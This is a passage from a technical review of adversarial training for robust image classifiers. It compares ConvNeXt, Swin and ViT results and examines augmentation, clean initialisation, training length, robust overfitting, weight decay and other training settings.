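Liu and colleagues trained both families in three sizes, up to nearly 200 million weights. They used PGD-3 at radius 4/255, with steps of two thirds of the radius and strong augmentation, and averaged the weights over training. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) add in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that the large models trained for 300 epochs with AdamW. Wang and colleagues list no pre-trained starting weights for the large models and put the compute for each at 5.3 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, about 2.2 times that of a B model.

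The published accuracies come from two sets of images. Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 random validation images, and later papers use the 5,000 RobustBench images.

| Model | 1,000 random images | 5,000 RobustBench images |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 54.3% | – |
| Swin-S | 55.6% | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.8% | 55.8% |
| Swin-B | 57.3% | 56.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 59.6% |

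Reznik and colleagues reproduced the results for both L models on the original 1,000 images, so the higher figures probably reflect that sample. The RobustBench figures are the ones to compare with other work.

Swin led ConvNeXt slightly at every size. On RobustBench, its lead was 17 images for the B models and about 55 for the L models, and each model was trained only once. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem reached 56.3% after 250 epochs, level with Swin-B, so changes to the stem and recipe can evidently close the gap between the two families at this size.

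Liu and colleagues attribute Swin's lead to its combination of self-attention and a shrinking grid. But they also find ConvNeXt competitive, and conclude that features common to modern designs, such as patch-based input, large filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers, matter most. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. The results for plain ViT support the shrinking grid as an explanation more than self-attention or the shared modern features. ViT-B also uses self-attention and patches, yet it reached only 49.7% on the 1,000 images, 7.6 points below Swin-B. That gap is far larger than the half point between Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B.

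Even so, this recipe probably understates what ViT can do. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained a ViT-B for 300 epochs with two attack steps and reached 53.5% robust accuracy on the RobustBench images. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B with a ConvStem reached 54.7%, only 1.5 points behind their ConvNeXt-B after the same training. The ViT-B was also more robust than the ConvNeXt-B to attacks outside the training norm, at 56.3% versus 49.1% in ℓ2 and 32.1% versus 23.3% in ℓ1.

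Liu and colleagues note that Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L have most of their blocks in the third of four stages (18 of 24 and 27 of 36, respectively) and few in the last. Peng and colleagues similarly redesigned ResNet-50 by moving blocks from the last stage to the earlier ones. ConvNeXt also led among convolutional networks, and Swin among transformers, under attacks transferred from other networks, which makes it less likely that gradient masking produced their lead.

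### The ranking with more data

Wang and colleagues compared ViT with ConvNeXt using a two-stage recipe that trains first on small images with a weak attack and then briefly on full-size images with a stronger one. They made the comparison once on ImageNet-1K and once on ImageNet-1K plus LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images.

| Training data | Model | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
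|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | ConvNeXt-B | 73.9% | 54.2% |
| With LAION-400M | ViT-L | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| With LAION-400M | ConvNeXt-L | 77.9% | 58.5% |

ConvNeXt led by 1.7 points in the first comparison and trailed by 3.7 in the second. One possible explanation is that transformers make better use of large datasets. Convolutions build in the assumption that nearby pixels are related, while a ViT has to learn this from examples, so the ViT should gain more from extra data.

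The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because model size and data changed together. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet-1K alone or a ConvNeXt-B trained with LAION-400M. They do report 54.7% for a ViT-L trained on ImageNet-1K alone, so for ViT the larger model accounted for about 2.2 points of the increase, and the extra data and longer training accounted for about 7.5.

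The large models were also less evenly matched than the B models. ViT-L has roughly 1.5 times as many weights as ConvNeXt-L and, judging by Wang and colleagues' compute totals, needs about 1.75 times as much computation per pass. The ImageNet recipe followed earlier work on training ViTs, which may also have favoured them. Some of the 3.7 points could therefore come from size or tuning.

### Why Swin did not fit small-image training

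Swin was missing from that comparison because it did not work with the small 112×112-pixel images that Wang and colleagues used in the first training stage to save computation. Swin halves its grid between network stages, but its attention windows stay at 7×7 positions.

| Image size | Grid in stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 56×56 | 28×28 | 14×14 | 7×7 |
| 112×112 | 28×28 | 14×14 | 7×7 | 3×3 |

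At the usual input size, the last grid fills exactly one window. At 112×112, the last grid is smaller than the window, and Wang and colleagues could not train the network effectively without changing its architecture. A smaller window might have solved the problem, but they did not pursue that option.

ViT and ConvNeXt adapt to smaller training images more easily than Swin. A ViT with 16×16 patches receives 49 patches instead of 196, and interpolation can adjust its position embeddings. ConvNeXt's filters slide over a grid of any size. Swin is still a good choice for training at full resolution, but choosing it means giving up training on smaller images, one of the most effective ways to save compute.

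### Recent tests of the same families

ConvNeXt and Swin have remained common choices. Reznik and colleagues looked at the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025. Four were Liu and colleagues' B and L models, and three more built on the L versions. Reznik's group chose ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, together with a robust ResNet-101 and ViT-B, to test whether any of them classifies images as people do.

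Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the four models confidently disagreed, and 60 people chose between the two models' answers. Each model agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to produce a disagreement between it and another model. The average had to be close to 50%, since only one model in each pair could agree with a person. But no model did much better than the rest, even though other people's majority choice predicted a person's answer about 85% of the time. When the researchers also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak positive match with people. Human-like classification is therefore not a strong reason to prefer either family.

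### Choosing by size and data

Published results support the following starting points for ℓ∞ robustness at 4/255.

| Weights | Training data | Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 million | ImageNet-1K | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 50.2%, against 48.1% for ViT-S with ConvStem |
| About 50 million | ImageNet-1K | ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem, or Swin-S | 1.3 points between the standard versions on 1,000 images |
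| About 90 million | ImageNet-1K | ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, or Swin-B | 56.3% and 56.2% |
| About 200 million | ImageNet-1K | Swin-L, or ConvNeXt-L if compute is short | 59.6% and 58.5% |
| 300 million or more | Hundreds of millions of images | ViT-L or larger | 62.2% for ViT-L under PGD-20, against 58.5% for ConvNeXt-L |

At 200 million weights, the choice can depend on the available compute. A ConvNeXt-L with a ConvStem and clean initialisation reached 57.7% robust accuracy, two points less than Swin-L, with about a third of the adversarial training compute. This comparison excludes the compute used for clean training.

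A very large ViT is a poor choice if the training data is only ImageNet-1K. In that setting, Wang and colleagues' ViT-H, the next size up from ViT-L, took more than three times as much compute as ViT-L and gained only 0.2 points under PGD-20. If attacks may use norms other than ℓ∞, a ViT with a ConvStem is worth considering even at 90 million weights, where it loses about 1.5 points under ℓ∞ attacks but gains seven to nine under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

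## Starting weights, augmentation and length of training

Published recipes differ in how strongly they distort the training images. Bai and colleagues saw a vision transformer's adversarial training collapse under heavy augmentation, and prevented this by introducing the distortions gradually. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) dropped heavy augmentation and got better results. *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) kept it and produced the most robust ImageNet model at the time. Differences in starting weights and length of training explain much of the disagreement between these findings.

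### What heavy augmentation does to an image

Light augmentation means random crops, usually with horizontal flips and sometimes with colour jitter (small random changes of colour). Heavy augmentation adds four methods, given below with the settings Singh and colleagues used.

| Method | Effect on the image | Effect on the label | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Applies randomly chosen distortions, such as rotation or a change of contrast | None | Two distortions, magnitude 9 |
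| MixUp | Blends two images | Blends the two labels in the same proportion | Strength 0.8 |
| CutMix | Pastes a rectangle from one image into another | Divides the label according to area | – |
| Random Erasing | Overwrites a random rectangle | None | Probability 0.25 |

For two images x_a and x_b with labels y_a and y_b, MixUp draws a random share λ between 0 and 1 and computes:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_a+(1-\lambda)x_b,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_a+(1-\lambda)y_b$$

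The attack then searches within the radius around the augmented image, so changes made by the augmentation do not count towards the radius. For example, if MixUp blends 70% of a dog photograph with 30% of a cat photograph, a pixel with a value of 200 in the dog photograph and 40 in the cat photograph becomes 152. With a radius of 4/255, the attack can change it to any value from 148 to 156.

The mixed label also changes what the attack aims for. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss on a blended image is the same blend of two ordinary losses:

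$$L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}+\delta),\tilde{y}\big)=\lambda L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}+\delta),y_a\big)+(1-\lambda)L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}+\delta),y_b\big)$$

An attack that maximises this loss targets both the dog and the cat, with more weight on the dog. The network therefore has to recognise two partly visible objects under attack.

### Collapse in the first epochs

Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with one PGD step and three of the four methods (RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix). The model had only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5. They concluded that augmentation and attack together had made the images too hard to learn from. When they instead increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's magnitude from 1 to 9, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 44%.

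They also tried removing the heavy augmentation and training the transformer with a ResNet recipe. This prevented the collapse, but clean accuracy was only 59.9%, which they attributed partly to overfitting. The ResNet recipe also replaced AdamW with SGD, and the change of optimiser now looks like the more likely cause. Debenedetti and colleagues later trained DeiT-S with light augmentation and AdamW and reached 66.8% clean and 37.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 66.5% and 35.5% for the version with phased-in augmentation. They also used a larger weight decay, so augmentation was not the only difference in this comparison either.

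The collapse may also depend on how training begins. Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S with heavy augmentation from the first epoch, and it reached 32.7% robust accuracy without collapsing. They suspected that it avoided collapse because they raised the learning rate to its peak over ten epochs, whereas Bai's group took five, but they did not test this directly.

### The light recipe

Debenedetti and colleagues began with XCiT-S12, a transformer that computes attention between feature channels. With the usual transformer recipe, it reached 28.7% robust accuracy, compared with 35.5% for a ResNet-50 with GELU, although XCiT performed better after ordinary training.

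To find the cause, they tried all sixteen combinations of the four heavy methods on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, keeping crops, flips and colour jitter in every run. They used an XCiT with only three million weights and tested it with APGD, the first attack in AutoAttack.

| Added augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (APGD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 39.2% |
| Random Erasing | 67.3% | 39.2% |
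| MixUp | 61.0% | 38.6% |
| MixUp and CutMix | 62.0% | 38.2% |
| RandAugment | 65.3% | 37.6% |
| All four | 56.6% | 35.4% |

The full set of augmentations lowered clean accuracy by ten points and robust accuracy by almost four. A small dataset normally needs more augmentation than a large one, because a network can memorise it more easily. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore expected light augmentation to be enough on the full ImageNet too, and tested this by changing the recipe one element at a time.

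| Training of XCiT-S12 on full ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.7% | 28.7% |
| Radius warm-up over ten epochs | 72.0% | 29.4% |
| Light augmentation | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Larger weight decay | 72.3% | 41.8% |

Light augmentation accounted for 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained. The radius warm-up added 0.7 points (33 of the 5,000 test images), compared with up to 4.4 points on the 100-class subset. Random Erasing, which had been harmless on the subset, lowered robust accuracy by 1.2 points on the full dataset.

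They then compared the usual and light recipes on other networks. PoolFormer resembles a transformer but replaces self-attention with simple averaging.

| Network | Robust accuracy, usual recipe | Robust accuracy, light recipe | Clean accuracy after ordinary training, usual recipe | Clean accuracy after ordinary training, light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.7% | 41.8% | 80.5% | 79.0% |
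| DeiT-S | 32.7% | 37.9% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.1% | 44.4% | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.1% | 34.7% | 76.8% | 75.7% |

The usual recipe was better than the alternative for all four networks in ordinary training but worse for all four in adversarial training. ConvNeXt-T did no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes under heavy augmentation, with or without radius warm-up. The recipes ranked the same way in adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks at radius 3. XCiT-S12 reached 29.4% with the usual recipe and 39.9% with the alternative, and ConvNeXt-T again collapsed with the usual recipe.

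Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that further regularisation may be unnecessary because adversarial training already regularises the network. They also suggest that learning to classify every point within the radius takes more capacity than ordinary training, and that heavily augmented images may use up capacity without improving generalisation enough to compensate. They measured how well attacks with few steps worked during training. Throughout the run, these attacks were more effective against the XCiT trained with the light recipe, so it learned from stronger adversarial examples.

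### Heavy augmentation over 300 epochs

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ViT-B from random weights with RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix. They used two PGD steps of 2.5/255 and trained for 300 epochs, raising the learning rate over the first 20. The network did not collapse, and it reached 76.9% clean accuracy and 54.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack combined with a further attack, on the whole validation set. Singh and colleagues list the model at 53.5%, possibly because they used different test images.

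The earlier record was 47.6%, for a large XCiT trained with the light recipe. Rebuffi and colleagues' result shows that heavy augmentation can work when training starts from random weights. It is weaker evidence for their conclusion that large models still benefit from strong augmentation during adversarial training, because they did not train the same ViT-B with light augmentation. Their network also differed from the XCiT in architecture and trained for almost three times as many epochs.

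Singh and colleagues attribute this success to the larger network and the longer run, which allows the learning rate to rise more gradually. The results for plain ViTs fit the explanation about the learning rate. Training collapsed with a five-epoch rise, produced a mediocre network with a ten-epoch rise and achieved a record result with a 20-epoch rise, though the last network was also about four times as large. The large ConvNeXt and Swin models from Liu and colleagues also fit the explanation, since they were trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation and apparently without pre-trained weights.

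The second attack step in the ViT-B recipe is worth keeping. In a variant that trained on both clean and adversarial images, Rebuffi and colleagues tried two one-step attacks, including N-FGSM, and both resulted in 0.0% robust accuracy. Two PGD steps gave 49.9% and five gave 50.3%.

That variant needed separate classification tokens for clean and adversarial images. A classification token is a learned vector that passes through the transformer along with the patches. When clean and adversarial images shared every weight, the ViT-B reached 82.4% clean accuracy but had no robustness. Distorted batch statistics, which Xie and Yuille had blamed for similar failures in ResNets, cannot explain this result because ViTs use layer normalisation. Training on adversarial images alone produced a more robust model than any of the mixed versions. It remains the safer choice for a ConvNeXt too, since layer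 normalisation evidently does not make mixed batches safe.

### Clean initialisation

The other way to make heavy augmentation work is clean initialisation, which starts adversarial training from a network that already classifies ordinary photographs well. Such a network has no robustness at 4/255, but its low loss on clean images considerably helps the early stages of training, according to Singh and colleagues. Their clean networks were trained on the same ImageNet-1K images, so the method adds no data. Most of the weights came from timm, a public library of image models.

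Comparing two ConvNeXt-T runs shows how much the starting weights matter. The network collapsed under heavy augmentation in Debenedetti's experiments, and Singh and colleagues also failed to train a ConvNeXt from random weights. Starting from clean weights, the same architecture reached 46.5% robust accuracy in 50 epochs. Too little capacity therefore can't explain the collapse, because the network that succeeded was no larger.

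Nearly all the clean networks were themselves trained with heavy augmentation, which may be part of the reason they tolerate it during adversarial training. They can already recognise blended and distorted images, so the attack is the only new element.

There were no public clean weights for the networks with a ConvStem. Singh and colleagues produced them as follows:

1. Copy the weights of every layer except the stem from the matching public network with a PatchStem.
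2. Give the new stem random weights.
3. Train the whole network in the ordinary way with heavy augmentation, for 100 epochs if it is small and 50 if it is medium or large.
4. Start adversarial training from the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy.

The resulting networks came within 0.5 to 1.1 points of the clean accuracy of their PatchStem counterparts. This preparation takes 100 passes per image for a small network, which adds two thirds to the compute for a 50-epoch run with two attack steps, but only 11% for a 300-epoch run. Someone short of compute could begin with a PatchStem network, whose weights are free to download.

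Singh and colleagues found that starting from an even better clean network did not help. They tried weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

| Network | Epochs | Robust accuracy from ImageNet-1K weights | Robust accuracy from ImageNet-21K weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 46.5% | 46.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 48.6% | 48.3% |
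| ViT-B | 50 | 50.0% | 49.6% |

The differences amount to 10 to 20 test images and go in both directions.

### The ablation row by row

Singh and colleagues added clean initialisation, then heavy augmentation, then longer training, keeping each earlier change. All runs used two APGD steps, and the figures below are AutoAttack accuracies at 4/255.

| Network | Random weights, crops only, 50 epochs | Clean initialisation | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs |
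|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Clean initialisation raised robust accuracy by 4.5 points for ConvNeXt-T, 7.3 for ViT-S and 9.9 for ViT-S with a ConvStem. Clean accuracy also rose, by 4.9 to 8.4 points. It is unusual for both to improve together. A stronger training attack, for example, generally raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. The gains in robust accuracy are at least four times the 1.1 points that a second attack step added to ConvNeXt-T.

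Heavy augmentation then added about five points for each ConvNeXt-T and almost nothing for the other four networks. Singh and colleagues also introduced label smoothing and weight averaging at this stage, but found neither had much effect on robustness.

Training for 300 epochs added about two points for each ConvNeXt-T model and between 3.8 and 5.7 points for the other models. ViT-S gained more than twice as much as ConvNeXt-T from the same additional compute.

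The gain from augmentation depends on comparing it with a weak baseline, which used random crops but no horizontal flips. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues added the light augmentation from Debenedetti's recipe as a middle option, again with clean initialisation and 50 epochs.

| Augmentation | ViT-S with ConvStem, clean | ViT-S with ConvStem, robust | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem, clean | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem, robust |
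|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 71.2% | 44.3% | 69.1% | 42.2% |
| Crops, flips and colour jitter | 70.1% | 43.6% | 70.2% | 45.3% |
| Heavy | 69.9% | 44.0% | 69.1% | 47.5% |

For ConvNeXt-T, flips and colour jitter accounted for 3.1 of the 5.3 points. Heavy augmentation raised robust accuracy by only 2.2 points over the light recipe and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1. For ViT-S, plain crops gave the highest clean and robust accuracy, although the differences in robust accuracy were small. None of these experiments tested the four heavy methods separately in models that started from clean weights, so a smaller combination could be better than the full set.

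### Why ViT and Isotropic ConvNeXt need more epochs

ViT and Isotropic ConvNeXt are isotropic, meaning that their grid never shrinks. Singh and colleagues explain their results by saying that heavy augmentation makes the learning problem more complex, and that isotropic networks, which are already harder to train, need more epochs to solve it.

Clean accuracy supports this explanation. In the 50-epoch runs, replacing crops with heavy augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points for Isotropic ConvNeXt and 1.6 for ViT-S, but raised it by 1.6 for ConvNeXt-T. A network that loses clean accuracy when its training images become harder has probably not finished learning. With 300 epochs, clean accuracy rose again, by 4.5 points for Isotropic ConvNeXt and 4.0 for ViT-S.

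Isotropic ConvNeXt uses convolutions but behaved almost exactly like ViT, so the need for special training here can't come only from lacking the built-in assumptions of convolutions, the reason researchers often give for transformers. Both networks use a coarse, constant grid, which is a more likely cause than self-attention. ConvNeXt-T also has about a quarter more weights, so size could explain a small part of the difference.

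The published runs do not isolate the benefit that isotropic networks plausibly gain from heavy augmentation in longer training. Singh and colleagues did not train an isotropic network for 300 epochs with crops alone, so the last column of the ablation combines the effect of longer training with any delayed benefit from augmentation. Without heavy augmentation, ViT-S might still have reached 44.0%, or it might have overfitted and done worse.

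Light augmentation is a reasonable choice for a ViT trained for only 50 epochs if the model will face only ℓ∞ attacks. Even in short runs, however, heavy augmentation raised ViT-S's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.3% under ℓ2 attacks and from 12.6% to 16.2% under ℓ1 attacks.

### Fifty epochs or 300

Training for 300 epochs instead of 50 takes six times as much compute. Larger networks gained about as much from longer training as ConvNeXt-T did. From 50 to 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem rose from 54.4% to 56.1%, and ViT-B with a ConvStem rose from 52.6% to 54.7%. Small isotropic networks gained much more from long training, but that extra gain had mostly disappeared at this larger size.

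These results contradict a claim by Mo and colleagues that longer training does not improve robustness. Singh and colleagues point out that the claim is based on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Longer training can still do harm on the full dataset, as it did for the ResNet-50 with ReLU in the *Smooth Adversarial Training* experiments. One possible cause is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. Heavy augmentation should reduce that risk by giving the network a different version of each image every time.

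A long run also needs a way to choose the final weights. Singh and colleagues set aside 4,000 ImageNet images, separate from the test set, and kept the checkpoint that was most robust on them. For small networks, they measured robustness with one APGD step. For larger networks, several checkpoints scored nearly the same on that test, so they used ten steps.

Clean initialisation does not replace a long schedule. The ViT-B that Rebuffi's group trained for 300 epochs from random weights was 3.5 points more robust than the standard ViT-B that Singh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs from clean weights. Among larger models, the ConvNeXt-L with clean initialisation ended slightly behind the one that Liu and colleagues apparently trained from random weights, though it needed far less adversarial training. Clean weights clearly save compute, but it is much less certain that they raise the highest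 accuracy a network can reach. Settling that would take two 300-epoch runs that differ only in their starting weights, which the ablation does not include.

### Ordinary training first: evidence from 2025

In *Ignition Phase* (2025), Wang and colleagues examined the same idea within a single run by replacing the first 20 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones. Robustness rose very quickly after the switch to adversarial training, within about five epochs for convolutional networks and ten for a small ViT. They suggest that ordinary training gives the network useful features, which adversarial training can then adjust rather than build from nothing. They also derive a bound on adversarial error that shrinks when the training distribution changes less from one round to the next, but they assume that ordinary training has this effect on the features and do not measure it.

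The final networks were more accurate on clean images but not consistently more robust.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, adversarial training throughout | Clean accuracy, ordinary training first | AutoAttack, adversarial training throughout | AutoAttack, ordinary training first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 71.3% | 36.3% | 36.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.1% | 45.9% | 16.6% | 16.2% |
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.5% | 48.7% | 46.5% |

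In a separate comparison, robust accuracy stayed at or slightly above the 40.1% of full adversarial training when the ordinary phase took up 10% to 30% of the epochs. At 50% it fell to 36.8%, presumably because too few adversarial epochs remained. With a 20-step attack, replacing 20 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones cut training time by 17%. The saving would be smaller with the two-step attacks common on ImageNet, about 13% by the rule for estimating training compute.

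Wang and colleagues lacked the compute to test the method on ImageNet. The closest test is an older ablation by Singh and colleagues, in which a clean start improved both clean and robust accuracy for all six networks. This supports the idea that features from ordinary training speed up adversarial training on the full dataset. But Singh and colleagues used fully trained clean networks and kept all 50 adversarial epochs, so they did not test whether ordinary epochs can replace adversarial ones without loss. The robustness gains on ImageNet were much larger, perhaps partly because of that difference and partly because the runs were short.

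*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pre-trained architectures adapted to six new datasets, using two loss functions and three ways of updating the weights, for 1,440 training configurations in total. Convolutional networks with supervised pre-training on large datasets often performed best. A network moving to a new dataset can gain from pre-training images that add little when the target is ImageNet-1K, so this finding is consistent with the ImageNet-21K result.

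*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) returns to radius warm-up, proposing a schedule for ε to reduce what it calls suboptimal transfer from non-robust starting weights. On full ImageNet, Singh and colleagues obtained their gains from clean weights without such a schedule.

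## Which training settings carry over from CIFAR-10

The results of adversarial training also depend on ordinary settings such as weight decay and batch size, which papers often mention only in an appendix. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, collected the settings of 21 published CIFAR-10 methods and found batch sizes from 32 to 256 and a fivefold range of weight decay. Small differences in these settings could change robust accuracy by about five points, enough to hide the benefit of a new method or be mistaken for one.

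Pang and colleagues warn that their CIFAR-10 findings may not hold on other datasets, and at least one does not hold on ImageNet. Replacing ReLU with GELU lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points in their tests but raised it by nine points in Bai's ImageNet ResNet-50.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually improves or holds steady as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust accuracy on test images can fall during adversarial training. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% just after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the network kept getting better at resisting the attack on its training images. This is called robust overfitting, because the network learns defences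 that work on its training images but do not generalise.

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal robust overfitting, since it rose slightly during the decline, from 86.1% to 86.6%. Robust accuracy on the training images doesn't reveal it either, whereas a stronger attack on those images does reveal catastrophic overfitting. A run can have one kind of overfitting without the other. When Rice and colleagues reduced the step size of single-step training to prevent catastrophic overfitting, robust accuracy still fell by six points after its peak.

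The underlying cause is uncertain, but a shortage of data fits the results better than excess capacity does. Of the remedies that Rice and colleagues tried on a ResNet-18, only extra images raised peak robust accuracy substantially. Wider networks, despite their greater capacity, had higher robust accuracy both at their peak and at the end of training, though the gap between the two remained.

| Remedy on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy at its peak | Robust accuracy at the end |
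|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Weight decay, best value | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (masks part of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| MixUp | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images, labelled by a classifier | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Early stopping here means keeping the checkpoint that is most robust on a validation set, which is a set of images held out from training. A validation set of 1,000 images was enough to come within 0.2 points of the best checkpoint. The final figure for training with extra images is low mainly because robust accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch, so that method also needs a validation set.

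Pang and colleagues tested another kind of early stopping, which stops the training attack early instead of the training run. It raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to as much as 86.6%. Accuracy fell by at most one point under PGD-10 but by about two points or more under AutoAttack, so PGD-10, the weaker test, understated the loss of robustness.

### Whether it appears on ImageNet-1K

Rice and colleagues also took a publicly released ResNet-50, adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255, and continued its training at a learning rate of 0.001. The table shows their error rates as accuracies.

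| Dataset and radius | Robust accuracy, peak | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy at the robust peak | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The ImageNet model's robust accuracy started at 33.6%, improved a little and then fell by more than 20 points. Rice and colleagues count this as robust overfitting, but the pattern differs from the one on the small datasets. Clean accuracy also fell by 13.5 points, and robust accuracy had a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs, so some of the loss may come from unstable training. The model's earlier schedule is unknown because its training logs could not be found.

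In the *Smooth Adversarial Training* experiments, a ResNet-50 with ReLU gained clean accuracy but lost robust accuracy when it trained for twice as long. This case is less dramatic and looks more like the CIFAR-10 pattern. ImageNet's larger size does not prevent this loss. It has far more images than CIFAR-10 in total, but only about 1,280 per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXts and ViTs improved when trained for 300 epochs instead of 50. Robust overfitting may still have occurred, because they kept the checkpoint that was most robust on 4,000 held-out images, and the results would not show a later decline. The improvement does show that heavily augmented training can last a long time before overfitting cancels the benefit. Early stopping is still worth carrying over. With 4,000 images, the standard error of a robust accuracy near 50% is about 0.8 points,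 which is too large to rank neighbouring checkpoints but small enough to detect a drop like the ResNet-50's.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues found that a small change in weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Of the three most common values, 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, the largest worked best. Smaller values let the network learn faster but overfit sooner. The largest value still worked best when they cut the learning rate before overfitting began, so robust overfitting does not explain the whole difference.

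Singh and colleagues varied weight decay on ImageNet in 50-epoch runs with clean initialisation and heavy augmentation. Both networks had a ConvStem.

| Weight decay | ViT-S, robust accuracy | ConvNeXt-T, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 44.0% | 47.2% |
| 0.05 (default) | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 37.2% | 27.5% |

Lowering the setting from its default had no impact, but ConvNeXt-T lost 20 points when it was raised tenfold, which makes setting it that high among the most damaging errors in the recipe. The paper nevertheless concludes that varying the setting around its default has no impact.

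Debenedetti's XCiT, by contrast, gained three points on ImageNet from a larger weight decay. It trained from random weights with light augmentation, so it may have needed the extra regularisation. Strong decay could also do more harm to a network that starts from weights already trained on clean images, by eroding them. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

Adversarial training on ImageNet is thus also sensitive to weight decay, but the best value from CIFAR-10 does not carry over. The values can't be compared directly because the CIFAR-10 ones are for SGD, which adds weight decay to the gradient, while AdamW applies it separately.

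### Label smoothing and weight averaging

Label smoothing takes a small share s of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it equally over all K classes. The correct class then has a target of 1 − s + s/K, and every other class has s/K. Pang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, s = 0.2 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.5% to 49.2% for a ResNet-18 and from 52.2% to 53.0% for a Wide ResNet.

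Label smoothing made little difference on ImageNet. In Singh and colleagues' runs, ViT-S scored 44.0%, 44.0% and 44.2% with smoothing of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and ConvNeXt-T scored 47.4%, 47.5% and 47.3%. The largest difference for either model is ten test images. Label smoothing may add little because MixUp and CutMix already produce mixed labels.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights that follows the trained ones slowly:

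$$\bar\theta \leftarrow d\,\bar\theta+(1-d)\,\theta$$

Weight averaging, in this version, keeps an exponential moving average of the model's weights during training and uses the averaged copy at the end. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) studied many such settings on small images in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*. Singh and colleagues list weight averaging and label smoothing among the improvements that came from that study and from Pang's.

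Singh and colleagues found that weight averaging had little or no effect on robustness on ImageNet, though they give no figures. They state the decay rate d as 0.9999 in one place and 0.999 in another, which at their batch size for small models would average over roughly eleven epochs or roughly one. Their learning rate falls almost to zero by the end of training, so the weights barely change in the last epoch, and an average over that epoch should be close to the final weights. Averaging could matter more in a run that ends at a high learning rate.

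In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) average the previous weights with the new ones after each epoch and continue training from the result. They give the previous weights a larger share as training proceeds. This makes the network change more slowly and reduces late overfitting, but the demonstration uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

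### Optimiser and gradient clipping

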